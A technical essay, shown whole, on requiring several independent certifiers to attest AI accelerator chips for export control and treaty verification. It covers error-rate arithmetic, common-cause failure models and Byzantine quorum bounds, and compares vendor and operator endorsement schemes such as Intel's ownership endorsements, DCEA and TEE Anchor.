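This example uses five certifiers, with p at 2 percent and q at 5 percent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for chip certifiers.

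| Endorsements required | False acceptance | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.0000003% (3 in a billion) | 22.6% |

Under a three-of-five rule, nearly all of the false acceptance probability comes from cases where exactly three certifiers wrongly accept. There are ten ways to pick three certifiers out of five, so the probability of this happening is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.008 percent.

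Accepting any one of five endorsements is worse than having a single certifier, because a cheat can succeed if any of the five fails. Requiring all five nearly eliminates false acceptance but locks out more than a fifth of legitimate chips. The rules in between make both errors rarer than a single certifier does, which no change to that certifier's strictness could achieve. The choice between three and four of five depends on which error does more harm. Requiring four instead of three makes false acceptance about a hundred times rarer and lock-out about twenty times more common. A confidential-computing customer might choose four, but two rival states probably should not.

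The meaning of p depends on how certifiers fail. An inspector who sometimes misreads a serial number makes scattered mistakes, and if all five certifiers were like that, roughly one in every 13,000 bad chips would pass the three-of-five rule. But a thief who steals a certifier's root key can use it repeatedly. If p is the chance of that kind of failure, there is about a 1 in 13,000 chance that every bad chip passes, and otherwise none do. The average share of bad chips that pass is the same in both cases, but a treaty partner could tolerate scattered errors much more easily. Most of the failures in the previous section were repeatable.

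### Adding a shared cause

These results look very good mainly because they assume independence. Reliability engineers, who met the problem in the backup equipment of nuclear plants, commonly correct for it with the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that strikes every component at once, and the remainder is independent. Applied to certifiers, it gives

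$$F_\beta = \beta p + (1-\beta p)\, F\big(n, k, (1-\beta)p\big)$$

The first term covers the case where the shared cause occurs and every certifier vouches falsely, so the number of endorsements required makes no difference. The second term covers the case where the shared cause does not occur and at least k certifiers fail separately, each at the reduced rate (1−β)p.

If a tenth of p comes from a shared cause, βp is 0.2 percent. False acceptance under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.008 percent to about 0.21 percent, 26 times as high. Adding more certifiers cannot bring it below 0.2 percent. The same correction applies to lock-out, where the shared cause might be a network outage or a change in the attestation format that several certifiers mishandle.

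| Rule | False acceptance, independent | False acceptance, a tenth shared | Lock-out, independent | Lock-out, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 certifier | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.21% | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0005% | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.51% |

If the certifiers were independent, each additional pair would make false acceptance at least ten times rarer. If a tenth of their failures are shared (β = 10 percent), going from three certifiers to five lowers the false acceptance rate by 0.09 percentage points, and going from five to seven lowers it by only 0.005. Reducing β works better. Requiring two of three certifiers to approve, with β at 5 percent, gives a rate of 0.21 percent, the same as requiring three of five with β at 10 percent. A scheme with three certifiers could therefore gain as much by replacing one with a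 body less like the others as by adding two more similar ones.

This depends on the certifiers being fairly reliable. If p is 10 percent instead of 2, with a tenth of mistakes still shared, false acceptance is 3.3 percent for two of three, 1.6 percent for three of five and 1.2 percent for four of seven. The sixth and seventh certifiers then still help somewhat, because independent mistakes remain common enough for the extra votes to reduce false acceptance.

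### How large the shared part might be

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, use the beta factor (β) and related models of simultaneous failure. Generic values of β run from about 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the components share an environment, a design or a maintenance crew. When there are no failure data, engineers estimate β by scoring. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes one such method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. An assessor grades the system on eight subfactors, adds up the points and divides by a fixed number. The best grade on all eight gives a β of 0.1 percent, and the worst gives 30 percent. Over that range, false acceptance in the three-of-five example rises from about 0.01 to 0.6 percent, so the grading matters far more than whether there are five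 certifiers or seven. The six questions about independence in the previous section could serve as subfactors for chip certifiers, but nobody has calibrated the points.

Software may be a better guide than pumps and valves to organisations that make judgements, because engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each used the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

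Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. With independent failures at the same rates, a majority of three would have been wrong less than once in the million cases. Because about a third of the failures remained after voting, β was roughly a third, slightly worse than the worst grade on the engineers' scoring sheet.

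Groups varied a lot around that average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never produced a wrong majority on the test. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to a few hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which programs written in different languages by different companies' agents got wrong in the same way. Certifiers that all work from one rulebook, as the laboratories that passed Infineon's chips did, run the same risk.

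Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the benefit of voting among programs with the benefit if the programs had been independent. They used twelve language models and 224 programming problems. When the programs came from a mix of models, groups of three got 43 percent of the possible benefit and groups of five got only slightly more, 44 percent. When a single model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 percent.

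These programs ran on ordinary test inputs, while a smuggler or a cheating state would look for claims that all the certifiers get wrong, which suggests that β should be higher for certifiers. However, a chip maker and a building inspector have much less in common than two programs written to the same specification, which suggests a lower β. On this evidence, a β of 1 percent would be hard to defend for chip certifiers, and 10 percent might well be too low for certifiers of the same type.

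The beta-factor model is also crude in assuming that any shared cause makes all the certifiers fail. The attacks on memory encryption affected both Intel and AMD but would not affect an inspector's report. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the finer alpha-factor model, which has a separate probability for failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

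The difference can change which rule is best. Suppose that only two of the certifiers share a cause, with the same 0.2 percent probability as before, and that each certifier's total p is still 2 percent. Under a two-of-three rule, the pair can get a false claim accepted on its own, and false acceptance is 0.30 percent. Under a three-of-five rule, the pair needs one more false endorsement, and false acceptance falls to about 0.02 percent. The fourth and fifth certifiers, which helped little when the shared cause affected everyone, are very useful when it affects only two.

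### Bounds for the worst case

An average over random failures can mislead when an attacker picks the targets. Someone who wants three false endorsements out of five will go after the three certifiers that are easiest to rob, deceive or bribe. Computer scientists who design systems to survive such attacks often avoid probabilities. They assume that up to f members suffer Byzantine failures, meaning that an adversary controls them and can make them lie, contradict themselves or stay silent, whichever does the most damage. They then ask how many members in total are needed to guarantee the right result.

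If f of the n certifiers may be dishonest, the number of endorsements needed to accept a claim, k, must be at least f+1, so that at least one comes from an honest certifier. The same f certifiers might instead refuse to endorse a true claim, so the n−f honest ones must be able to reach the threshold without them. This means n−f must be at least f+1, so n must be at least 2f+1. Tolerating one dishonest certifier therefore requires three certifiers and a threshold of two, and tolerating two requires five certifiers and a threshold of three.

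Honest certifiers can also go silent, for example because of a power cut, a bankruptcy or a sanctions law. *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* counts lying and silent members separately, since a system may have to survive more silent members than lying ones. If c honest certifiers may be silent in addition to the f liars, the remaining n−f−c must still number at least f+1, so n ≥ 2f+c+1. The threshold stays at f+1, because a silent certifier endorses nothing false.

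The derivation assumes that honest certifiers are always right, that nobody can forge another certifier's signature, and that the relying party can collect the endorsements itself. It also assumes that the claim is fixed, but a registry, such as a shared list of declared chips or revoked keys, keeps changing, and an old entry with a valid signature looks as genuine as a new one. Malkhi and Reiter (1998) point out in *Byzantine quorum systems* that a faulty server can exploit this without forging anything. It can hide the revocation of a stolen key by ignoring the update and continuing to send out the old version.

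Suppose that n certifiers, up to f of them dishonest, each keep a copy of the registry, and that the network connecting them may delay messages for any length of time. Someone who sends an update can count on only n−f confirmations, because the other f may never come. Someone who later reads the registry can also count on only n−f replies. These two groups of certifiers have at least n−2f members in common. At least one shared member must be honest, or the reader might never see the update. Since up to f of the shared members could be dishonest, n−2f must be at least f+1, so n must be at least 3f+1.

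| What the scheme must survive | Certifiers needed | How many must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liar | 3 | 2 |
| 1 liar and 1 silent | 4 | 2 |
| 1 liar and 2 silent | 5 | 2 |
| 2 liars | 5 | 3 |
| 2 liars and 1 silent | 6 | 3 |
| 1 liar, signed registry | 4 | 3 |
| 2 liars, signed registry | 7 | 5 |

The table lists five certifiers twice because they can protect either against two liars or against one liar and two absentees. The operator of the scheme sets the threshold at three for the first case and at two for the second.

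The registry figures also assume that entries are signed. Without signatures, liars could invent a new entry as well as hide one, and Malkhi and Reiter show that the scheme then needs more than 4f certifiers to tolerate f liars. The reader has to find f+1 certifiers that report the same entry. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that the liars are too few to fake this agreement. With one liar, signing the entries reduces the number of certifiers needed by one.

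Existing designs use several TEEs on these principles. The messaging service Signal's SVR3 system splits the secret a user needs to recover an account into shares and keeps them in Intel, AMD and Amazon TEEs, so breaking one is not enough to obtain the secret. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a committee of 3t+1 members that tolerates t corrupt ones and can expel compromised members and admit new ones. They assume that every version of every TEE needs its own exploit and that an attacker never controls more than t members at once.

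That assumption is hard to accept after DDRop and Battering RAM, each of which worked on both Intel's and AMD's processors. The committee's size may also be a misleading measure of its strength. Xu and colleagues built their prototype for three TEEs (Intel's SGX and TDX, and one from the Chinese company Hygon) and measured performance with up to 61 members, which allows for 20 corrupt ones. If 61 members were divided among only three types, at least one type would have at least 21. An exploit that worked on all machines of that type would break the committee, however many members it had. Habib and colleagues avoid this by counting makers instead of machines, so a thousand Intel servers provide one endorsement. They list TEEs from four makers, but they had to emulate Arm's, which was not yet publicly available.

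### Sets of certifiers that may fail together

Counting works when any f certifiers are as likely to fail together as any other f. For cases where they aren't, Malkhi and Reiter replace the number f with a list of sets, called a fail-prone system. Each set contains members that might all be faulty at once, for instance because they are physically close, have the same administrator or run the same hardware and software. Malkhi and Reiter assume that at any moment all the faulty members lie within one of the sets, though nobody knows which.

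A relying party accepts a claim only if the certifiers endorsing it do not all belong to a single set on the list, since otherwise all of them might be lying. To avoid lock-outs when every member of one set stays silent, the remaining certifiers must be able to satisfy this rule on their own. This is possible only if no two sets on the list together include all the certifiers. Otherwise, when the members of one set stayed silent, the remaining certifiers would all belong to the other, and the relying party would have to reject their endorsements. If the list consists of all groups of f certifiers, n must be at least 2f+1. For a signed registry, no three sets may together include all the certifiers. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) calls this condition Q³ and describes it as the general form of n > 3f.

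A chip's location might be certified by the data-centre operator, an auditor the operator pays, the chip maker's location service, the customs service of the maker's country, or a foreign inspectorate. The operator and the auditor form one set because the payment could make them fail together. The maker and the customs service form another because one government can direct both, so they might also fail together. The inspectorate forms a set by itself. Endorsements from the operator and the auditor are not enough because both come from the same set, so a second endorsement must come from a different set, such as the maker's.

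A simple count of certifiers cannot express which ones may fail together. Because two may do so, the count would have to require endorsements from three of the five for every claim. If the operator and auditor turned corrupt and refused to endorse a legitimate chip, all three of the others would have to endorse it. At the illustrative refusal rate of 5 percent each, that would lock out 14 percent of legitimate chips. Under a rule based on the sets of certifiers that may fail together, endorsements from the inspectorate and either the maker or the customs service would suffice, and about 5 percent would be locked out.

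However, if the operator and the inspectorate both went wrong for unrelated reasons, the rule based on sets would accept their false claim, while three of five would not. Guarding against this means adding that pair to the list, and adding every possible pair brings back three of five exactly. The list depends on knowing which certifiers could fail together, so undisclosed ownership, as in the WoSign case, would make it wrong without anyone noticing.

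The sets do show when extra certifiers are useless. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all belong to one set if the danger is an order from the US government, so no rule that relies on those three alone can guard against it. Two camps of certifiers are not enough either if the members of each camp might lie together, because the two sets then include every certifier. Adding ten members to either camp would not help, but adding one certifier outside both would make a workable rule possible.

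Attackers can also use a published list to see which combinations of failures the scheme cannot withstand. Malkhi and Reiter offer an alternative for registries, in which readers do not know the list and take the version that most servers report. It requires at least 5f servers to tolerate f faulty ones, against 3f+1 for signed entries. Chip certification would probably gain little from hiding the list, since anyone can look up who owns or pays a certifier, and treaty partners would want to see the rule.

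### What each extra certifier costs

Every certifier needs staff and a secure place for its keys, and one that inspects location needs access to the building. A certifier may also learn things the owner wants to keep private, such as how many chips the owner has. Each certifier adds software for the relying party to run, which is easy to overlook because certifiers don't budget for it.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examines this last drawback. Each TEE platform has its own attestation format, so a verifier needs separate code to read each one. Cloud providers add to the number of formats by wrapping the makers' formats in their own. Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, counts Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as four platforms, because each comes both plain and in Microsoft Azure's wrapping. In all, it has eleven modules for reading these formats.

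The modules read data that an attacker may have written, and they rely on large libraries in languages that do little to prevent memory errors. In Trustee, they run inside the verifier, so a flaw in one module can compromise the verification of every platform, including those whose own modules are sound. In terms of the beta-factor model, each new platform slightly increases the risk of a common-cause failure.

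That addition can easily outweigh the benefit. In the example with a tenth of p shared, going from three of five to four of seven reduces false acceptance by about 0.005 percentage points. If both new certifiers bring their own module, the change is worthwhile only if each module has less than roughly a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and uses to take over the verifier. This threshold is illustrative, like the rates behind it, but it is a demanding standard for code that parses hostile input.

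TrustMee removes most of the problem by changing where the code runs. The attesting machine names or sends the program that can check its evidence. The verifier computes the program's hash, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it), and records the hash and the signer in the result. The relying party sets a policy listing the programs or signers it accepts for each platform. The verifier must choose the policy without using the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label the evidence as Intel's and have its result judged by the rules for Intel.

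Supporting another platform then adds no platform-specific code to the verifier. The sandbox does add some time. Checking AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, it took 1.47 times as long as in Trustee, a difference of under 3 milliseconds. Intel checks were slightly faster than Trustee's because Sadri Sinaki and colleagues replaced Intel's library with a faster one.

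A faulty program that the policy has approved can still make false claims, but only about its own platform. The sandbox therefore limits what would have been a shared failure to one certifier, which the others can outvote. The certifiers still share the sandbox software, though, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues found two past flaws in its compiler that could have let a program escape on ordinary server processors.

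### Whether anyone can measure the rates

A sceptic could object that all these percentages are invented, because certifiers fail rarely and their worst failures may stay secret for decades. The formula's answer would then be no more reliable than its inputs, even if it is calculated to two decimal places.

The objection is weakest for q, which an owner or regulator can measure by submitting chips known to be legitimate and recording how often each certifier refuses or fails to answer. A few months of ordinary operation would supply thousands of cases. The same records also give the shared part of q, which is how often several certifiers are unavailable at the same time.

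To estimate p, the probability that a certifier accepts a false claim, testers can submit claims they know to be false. If a certifier rejects all of 150 such claims, testers can be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 2 percent of claims of that kind. Showing that a whole scheme stays below 0.2 percent takes about 1,500 rejections in a row, and confirming the 0.008 percent rate for a three-of-five scheme with independent certifiers would take nearly 40,000. The larger difficulty is that testers can only try attacks they know. A test programme in 2024 would probably not have included an attack using a memory interposer that cost under $1,000.

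Records of past failures help a little. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, analysed more than 1,300 instances of misconduct or error by web certificate authorities. They found several authorities whose business models favoured issuing certificates over following the rules. Outsiders can watch this industry, and its failures are evidently common enough to count. Like the cases in the previous section, the count doesn't give a failure rate, but chip certification doesn't have even this much of a public record.

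The shared fraction is the hardest to estimate, and it matters most. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how failures divide between single and joint ones, even after decades of data on industrial equipment. Estimates can be too high as well as too low. The NRC, the US regulator of nuclear power, warns that uncertainty in these models can exaggerate the potential for joint failure and so distort decisions about risk. A chip scheme that overestimated β might reject a useful second certifier in the belief that it would fail whenever the first did.

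The objection also applies to the worst-case bounds. They contain no probabilities, but someone still has to choose f. Designing for two liars out of five means judging that three are unlikely enough to ignore. If certifiers are independent and p is 2 percent, the chance of three or more liars is the same 0.008 percent as before. The bounds do make the assumption easier to argue about, because a diplomat can dispute whether three named bodies would ever lie together without estimating a probability.

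Some conclusions also hold for almost any plausible inputs. With β at 30 percent, the worst grade on the engineers' sheet, moving from one certifier to two of three still cuts false acceptance from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, or from 10 percent to 4.4 percent if the certifiers are poor. Moving to three of five is worthwhile when the likely shared causes of failure affect two certifiers at a time, or when individual certifiers are unreliable. Seven certifiers are hard to justify for a single claim unless they are both poor and very different from one another. For a claim that only one body can check, such as whether a key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU, finding a second way to check it has to come before choosing a threshold.

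## Schemes that add a second certifier to the chip maker

A maker's certificate doesn't show who holds a chip after the sale. The operator of the data centre that houses the chip knows, and several schemes now let the operator vouch for it in a form that a verifier can check. Most of these schemes respond to the physical attacks of 2025. Nearly all of them use the chip ID that a server TEE exposes and the chip's maker has certified. The verifier can refuse a machine's attestations unless an organisation it trusts has vouched for that ID.

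The operator's endorsement makes a stolen key less useful, though it doesn't make the maker's endorsement more reliable. Sakurai points out that the maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the chip it came from. A forger who extracts a key from his own server therefore still presents that server's chip ID, which no trusted operator has endorsed. A maker that keeps copies of its chips' keys could still forge an attestation for a chip that an operator has endorsed.

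### AMD's provider key

AMD had a scheme of this kind before the attacks, in which it derives an attestation key, called a VLEK, from a cloud provider's seed. To get a VLEK, the provider gives AMD the machine's chip ID and firmware versions. Once the provider installs the key, the processor's firmware signs attestations with it, and the verifier learns from AMD's certificate which provider the machine belongs to.

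This is convenient for the verifier, but it hardly adds a second certifier, because AMD signs the certificate at the provider's request. Anyone who steals AMD's root key or can compel AMD to sign therefore defeats both statements. As the issuer, AMD also has to withdraw the certificate if the provider loses a machine. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documents allow organisations other than cloud providers to obtain a VLEK.

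Accounts differ on how many machines an attacker could impersonate with one leaked VLEK. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, describe a key that depends on both the chip ID and the provider's seed, while Sakurai mentions only the seed. If all of a provider's machines with the same firmware shared a key, an attacker who obtained it from one machine could impersonate the others.

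### Intel's ownership endorsements

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), written for the IETF, defines a small signed file that names one machine and one owner. The owner's side signs the file instead of Intel, and the verifier needs a separate trust anchor for the signer.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that POE uses two identifiers. (Flashbots builds trading software for the Ethereum blockchain and runs much of it in TEEs.) Each processor has a permanent registration number, and the machine as a whole generates an instance identity when it first starts. A factory reset replaces the instance identity.

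The provider records the registration numbers of the processors it buys. When the provider installs a machine, Intel signs a manifest that links the machine's instance identity to its processors. The provider checks those processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement for the instance identity. Later, the verifier does the normal Intel check and then compares the identity in Intel's certificate with the one in the endorsement. Without Intel's manifest, somebody could build a machine from processors that were never in the provider's inventory and try to get an endorsement for it.

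Every endorsement must have a start date and an end date, but the format sets no maximum length. Intel's software defaults to five years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods because the format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, and they suggest renewing it when Intel issues security updates. A provider can also end an endorsement by resetting the machine, since the old file then no longer matches. A reset also helps after a key leak, because someone who stole a key before the reset can still forge attestations, but only under the old identity.

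Someone other than the chip's owner can sign the endorsement that names the owner. This may matter little to a cloud customer, but in export control the owner may be the party under suspicion. An inspector could sign an endorsement naming the buyer as owner, and the verifier would then rely on the inspector's word instead of the buyer's.

Adoption has been slow. In mid-2026, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that the tools had not shipped. It predicted that providers would wait even after the release, because Intel has described a later version that puts the endorsement inside the quote, which would make an early system for distributing separate files obsolete. Intel has since released a first version of its generator. According to Benny_Intel's notice on Intel's user forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, it extracts the identifiers that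 an endorsement needs.

Flashbots and Sakurai disagree about whether POE could spread to other makers' chips. Flashbots sees nothing in the design that only Intel could implement, while Sakurai objects that Intel has built it around its own identifiers and attestation software. Both points seem right, since AMD could copy the idea but not use the present format.

### Google's host registry and other providers' signatures

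Google publishes a list instead of signing a certificate for each machine. Under the procedure in Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the verifier checks the Intel quote, takes the chip ID from Intel's certificate and requests the record for that ID from a public Google address. If Google runs the machine, the record gives its region and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. In Google's example, the region is "us-central1", which identifies the country but not the building.

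Google also writes a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into a field of the quote, so that one customer can't pass off another's quote as its own. The field proves little by itself, because whoever launches a virtual machine chooses what goes in it. Someone with a server in a basement could copy Google's value, but the registry lookup would expose the server.

The lookup closes a gap in Google's service that the Ritual engineer had complained about. Flashbots has added it to its verification software, where it takes a single web request. Flashbots still prefers POE, which any hosting company could adopt.

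In Google's procedure, the verifier relies on having fetched the registry record from Google's own address and doesn't check a signature on it. This is adequate for a customer deciding on the spot but awkward for a regulator who may later need to prove what the record contained. Google can withdraw a machine by deleting its record, and the change would reach every verifier at its next lookup.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares Microsoft's and Amazon's own operator signatures. Microsoft's confidential virtual machines include a virtual trusted platform module (TPM), which is software that records what a machine loads and signs the record. The certificate for the TPM's key leads to a Microsoft root, which shows that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud. But the Intel measurement covers Microsoft's software layer rather than the customer's system,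 and outsiders can't confirm that the running copy of that layer matches the published source. In Amazon's Nitro system, one Amazon signature covers both the hardware and the operator. Nitro is the easiest of these schemes to verify, but Amazon is the only certifier.

Secret Network, the blockchain that the WireTap researchers infiltrated, now uses Microsoft's signature to decide which servers to admit. Servers in Microsoft's cloud can join without individual approval, while others need a place on a list or a vote by the network's members.

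### Checking the host's software as well

An endorsement of ownership doesn't cover the software that the operator runs underneath the customer's virtual machine. The same essay describes BadAML, an attack from that layer in which the host supplies start-up tables containing code that the virtual machine's kernel executes with access to protected memory. A customer may trust a large provider not to tamper with its own servers and still worry about a rogue administrator changing the hypervisor.

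Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed largely at Flashbots, tries to verify both the machine and this software. It uses Intel's attestation together with one from a TPM that the data centre's owner has certified. In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole server and the verifier trusts none of its ordinary software:

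1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM into registers of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
3. The protected virtual machine includes the same hash in its Intel attestation.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both attestations. It follows one signature to Intel and the other to the data centre's owner, then checks that the hash and the start-up measurements agree.

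The comparison is meant to stop an attacker from running the workload at home while forwarding TPM requests to a legitimate cloud server. Matching measurements alone can't rule this out, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. DCEA therefore depends on the TPM's certificate and the restricted key to identify the machine. In the simpler version, where the provider runs the virtual TPM, nothing in the hardware restricts the key, so the verifier has to trust the provider to manage it properly.

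Rezabek and colleagues give a security proof in a framework called universal composability. It aims to show that DCEA is as good as an imaginary TEE that could truthfully report that it was in the cloud. The adversary in the proof controls the host's operating system, its hypervisor and every message between the parties. However, the proof assumes that:

- Intel and the TPM maker issue only authentic keys, and the processor isolates virtual machines as specified;
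- the data centre's owner certifies only its own TPMs;
- nobody tampers physically with the servers or their supply chain;
- attackers have no hardware flaw that was unknown at deployment;
- nobody can forge a hardware signature.

One step also relies on a result that the framework's own paper labels a conjecture.

The assumption that attackers can't forge signatures is the most troublesome, because TEE.fail showed that they can forge Intel's. A forger with a key from any suitable Intel server could write the hash of a real data-centre TPM's key into a false attestation, then forward the verifier's nonce to the genuine cloud server and pass on the TPM's answer. DCEA's checks would probably accept both the attestation and the answer, since they don't compare the Intel chip ID with a list of the provider's machines. POE does make that comparison, and Rezabek and colleagues suggest using it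 with DCEA as extra protection. Against a forger with a stolen Intel key, however, the combination looks essential.

DCEA also requires more of cloud providers, and of the five that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google fully supported both versions on Intel TDX. The current design doesn't work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record measurements after launch. Sakurai adds that relying on a TPM exposes the scheme to attacks on TPMs, such as TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on signing keys that required no physical access.

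### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, needs no TPM and lets any organisation act as the second certifier. An administrator takes the chip ID from data signed by the maker, checks the signature, and puts the ID into an ordinary certificate, which the organisation signs under its own root. The verifier first completes the maker's attestation check, then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two chip IDs.

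The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD to act, and it publishes a revocation list. Verifiers can choose whether to check this list, so a machine with a revoked certificate will still pass if the check is left off.

The weakest point is enrolment. For Intel machines, the software checks only Intel's certificate and relies on the administrator to have obtained it from a machine in the organisation's own building. A careless or bribed administrator could enrol a certificate from a server elsewhere, and the software would produce a valid endorsement for it in about 6 milliseconds. Sakurai excludes such mismanagement from the threat model and makes the organisation responsible for it.

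The published timings for TEE Anchor and DCEA measure different work:

| Operation | Time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor, extra time per check, Intel TDX | 5.2 ms (36% on top of the normal check) | Google cloud instance with 4 virtual processors; at least 200 runs |
| TEE Anchor, extra time per check, Intel SGX | 5.5 ms (4.5% on top) | Microsoft cloud instance, using Microsoft's remote verifier; at least 200 runs |
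| TEE Anchor with revocation list | Under 1 ms more | Same two instances |
| DCEA, quote from a virtual TPM | About 300 ms | Cloud virtual machine; 500 runs |
| DCEA, quote from a physical TPM | About 550 ms | Single-tenant server; 500 runs |

TEE Anchor's figures cover checking a certificate the verifier already has, but not fetching it, and Sakurai leaves certificate distribution for others to solve. DCEA's figures are for producing a new signature in a TPM. A complete DCEA check in Google's cloud took roughly 600 milliseconds, including about 50 milliseconds for Intel's attestation and 200 for comparing the measurements. On the researchers' own server, Intel's attestation alone took 1.1 seconds.

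For most uses, the difference in speed shouldn't determine the choice between them. A customer checks a machine before sending it a model or opening a session, when a half-second delay is acceptable. In the SGX test, the normal check took about 120 milliseconds because it involved a remote service, so the network can easily add more delay than TEE Anchor does. A better basis for choosing is whether the verifier needs evidence about the host's software.

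### One organisation or a vote

With TEE Anchor, one organisation decides which machines to endorse. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that mostly build on blockchains and TEEs, instead keeps a shared registry that links chip IDs to physical locations. Sakurai reports that adding a machine requires a majority vote and that verifiers fetch the list of approved chips and the revocation list from a central database. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the registry as append-only and says that several members check and sign every entry.

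The alliance plans three levels of evidence. By mid-2026 only one was in operation, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. A second would use DCEA, and a third would monitor machines continuously. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that having witnesses verify each processor won't scale, and that the public could not query the registry's log.

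A vote stops one dishonest member from adding a machine alone. If five members visited a server separately, a majority rule would bring the benefits calculated in the previous section. But if one member visits and the other four accept its report, the vote still relies on a single certifier. Some members also have an interest in the outcome. Phala, one of the companies behind the effort, rents servers from hosting companies that provide no endorsement of their own, and it hopes to use the registry to vouch for them.

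An online commenter alleges that the list has already included a machine it shouldn't have. According to the commenter, a participant in a video discussion held by Phala was surprised to learn that hardware in his garage was on the list. The story is second-hand and comes without a chip ID or a registry entry, so it is weak evidence of an error. If it is true, the members may have relied on a host's reputation instead of inspecting the site. The entry might even have been accurate, if the witness had confirmed only that the provider controlled the machine and not that strangers couldn't reach it. A registry needs to record those two findings separately.

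An organisation deciding alone can act faster, which matters most when a machine goes missing. It can also endorse whatever it likes, so the assurance TEE Anchor provides depends on which organisation the verifier chooses to trust. A bank checking its own servers loses nothing by deciding alone, but an exporter's government checking a foreign buyer would get very little assurance from the buyer's own certificate.

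### When an endorsed machine leaves the building

None of these endorsements shows where a machine is when it is checked. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, calls them snapshots that depend on the provider's inventory. An operator could move an endorsed machine out of its building, and the machine's attestations would still pass until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

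Suppose a provider endorses a server for five years, POE's default, and a thief steals it after six months. The thief won't perform a factory reset, and Flashbots notes that an ordinary restart leaves the instance identity unchanged. He can attach an interposer, read the server's secrets and pass every check for another four and a half years unless someone withdraws the endorsement.

DCEA's more elaborate evidence doesn't prevent this either, because it shows that the processor and the TPM are together but not that they are in the data centre. The TPM is part of the server, so a thief who takes the server takes both. After the theft, the two attestations still come from the same machine, the start-up measurements are still correct and the data centre's certificate for the TPM is still valid.

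An honest provider can limit the damage by noticing the loss quickly and by signing for shorter periods. With 30-day endorsements, the thief would have a month at most. Renewing the endorsements of 100,000 machines every month at TEE Anchor's enrolment speed would take only about two hours of processor time a year. Confirming that each machine is still there takes much more work, but a provider that renews endorsements automatically from an outdated inventory will keep renewing the stolen server's.

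Google's registry has a small advantage here, because its timestamp lets a verifier reject hosts that Google hasn't provisioned recently. But that would need a predictable provisioning schedule, which Google doesn't promise in its instructions.

Short periods do not stop an operator who is part of the fraud, because it would just renew. It might not even need to give up the machine. TEE.fail takes minutes, so the operator could remove a server for an afternoon, extract its attestation key and return the server before the next inspection. The key could then be used elsewhere, under the ID of a chip that the inspector had just seen in its proper rack. To catch this, an outsider needs evidence about the period between visits, such as seals or intrusion records. Rezabek and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures with intrusion records for machines outside the cloud, and the Proof of Cloud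 Alliance lists tamper-evident radio tags among its possible measures.

For export control and treaties, an operator's endorsement adds little if the operator might cheat. The POE and TEE Anchor signing formats are still useful because both let someone other than the operator sign. An inspectorate could endorse the chips it had seen and sealed, with each endorsement expiring at the next scheduled visit.

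### Host processors and GPUs

All six schemes identify the server's main processor, and none of the published designs endorses the GPUs attached to it.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Who can withdraw the endorsement | Hardware covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, at the provider's request | AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| POE | The owner or another signer | The signer; a factory reset also ends it | Intel SGX and TDX |
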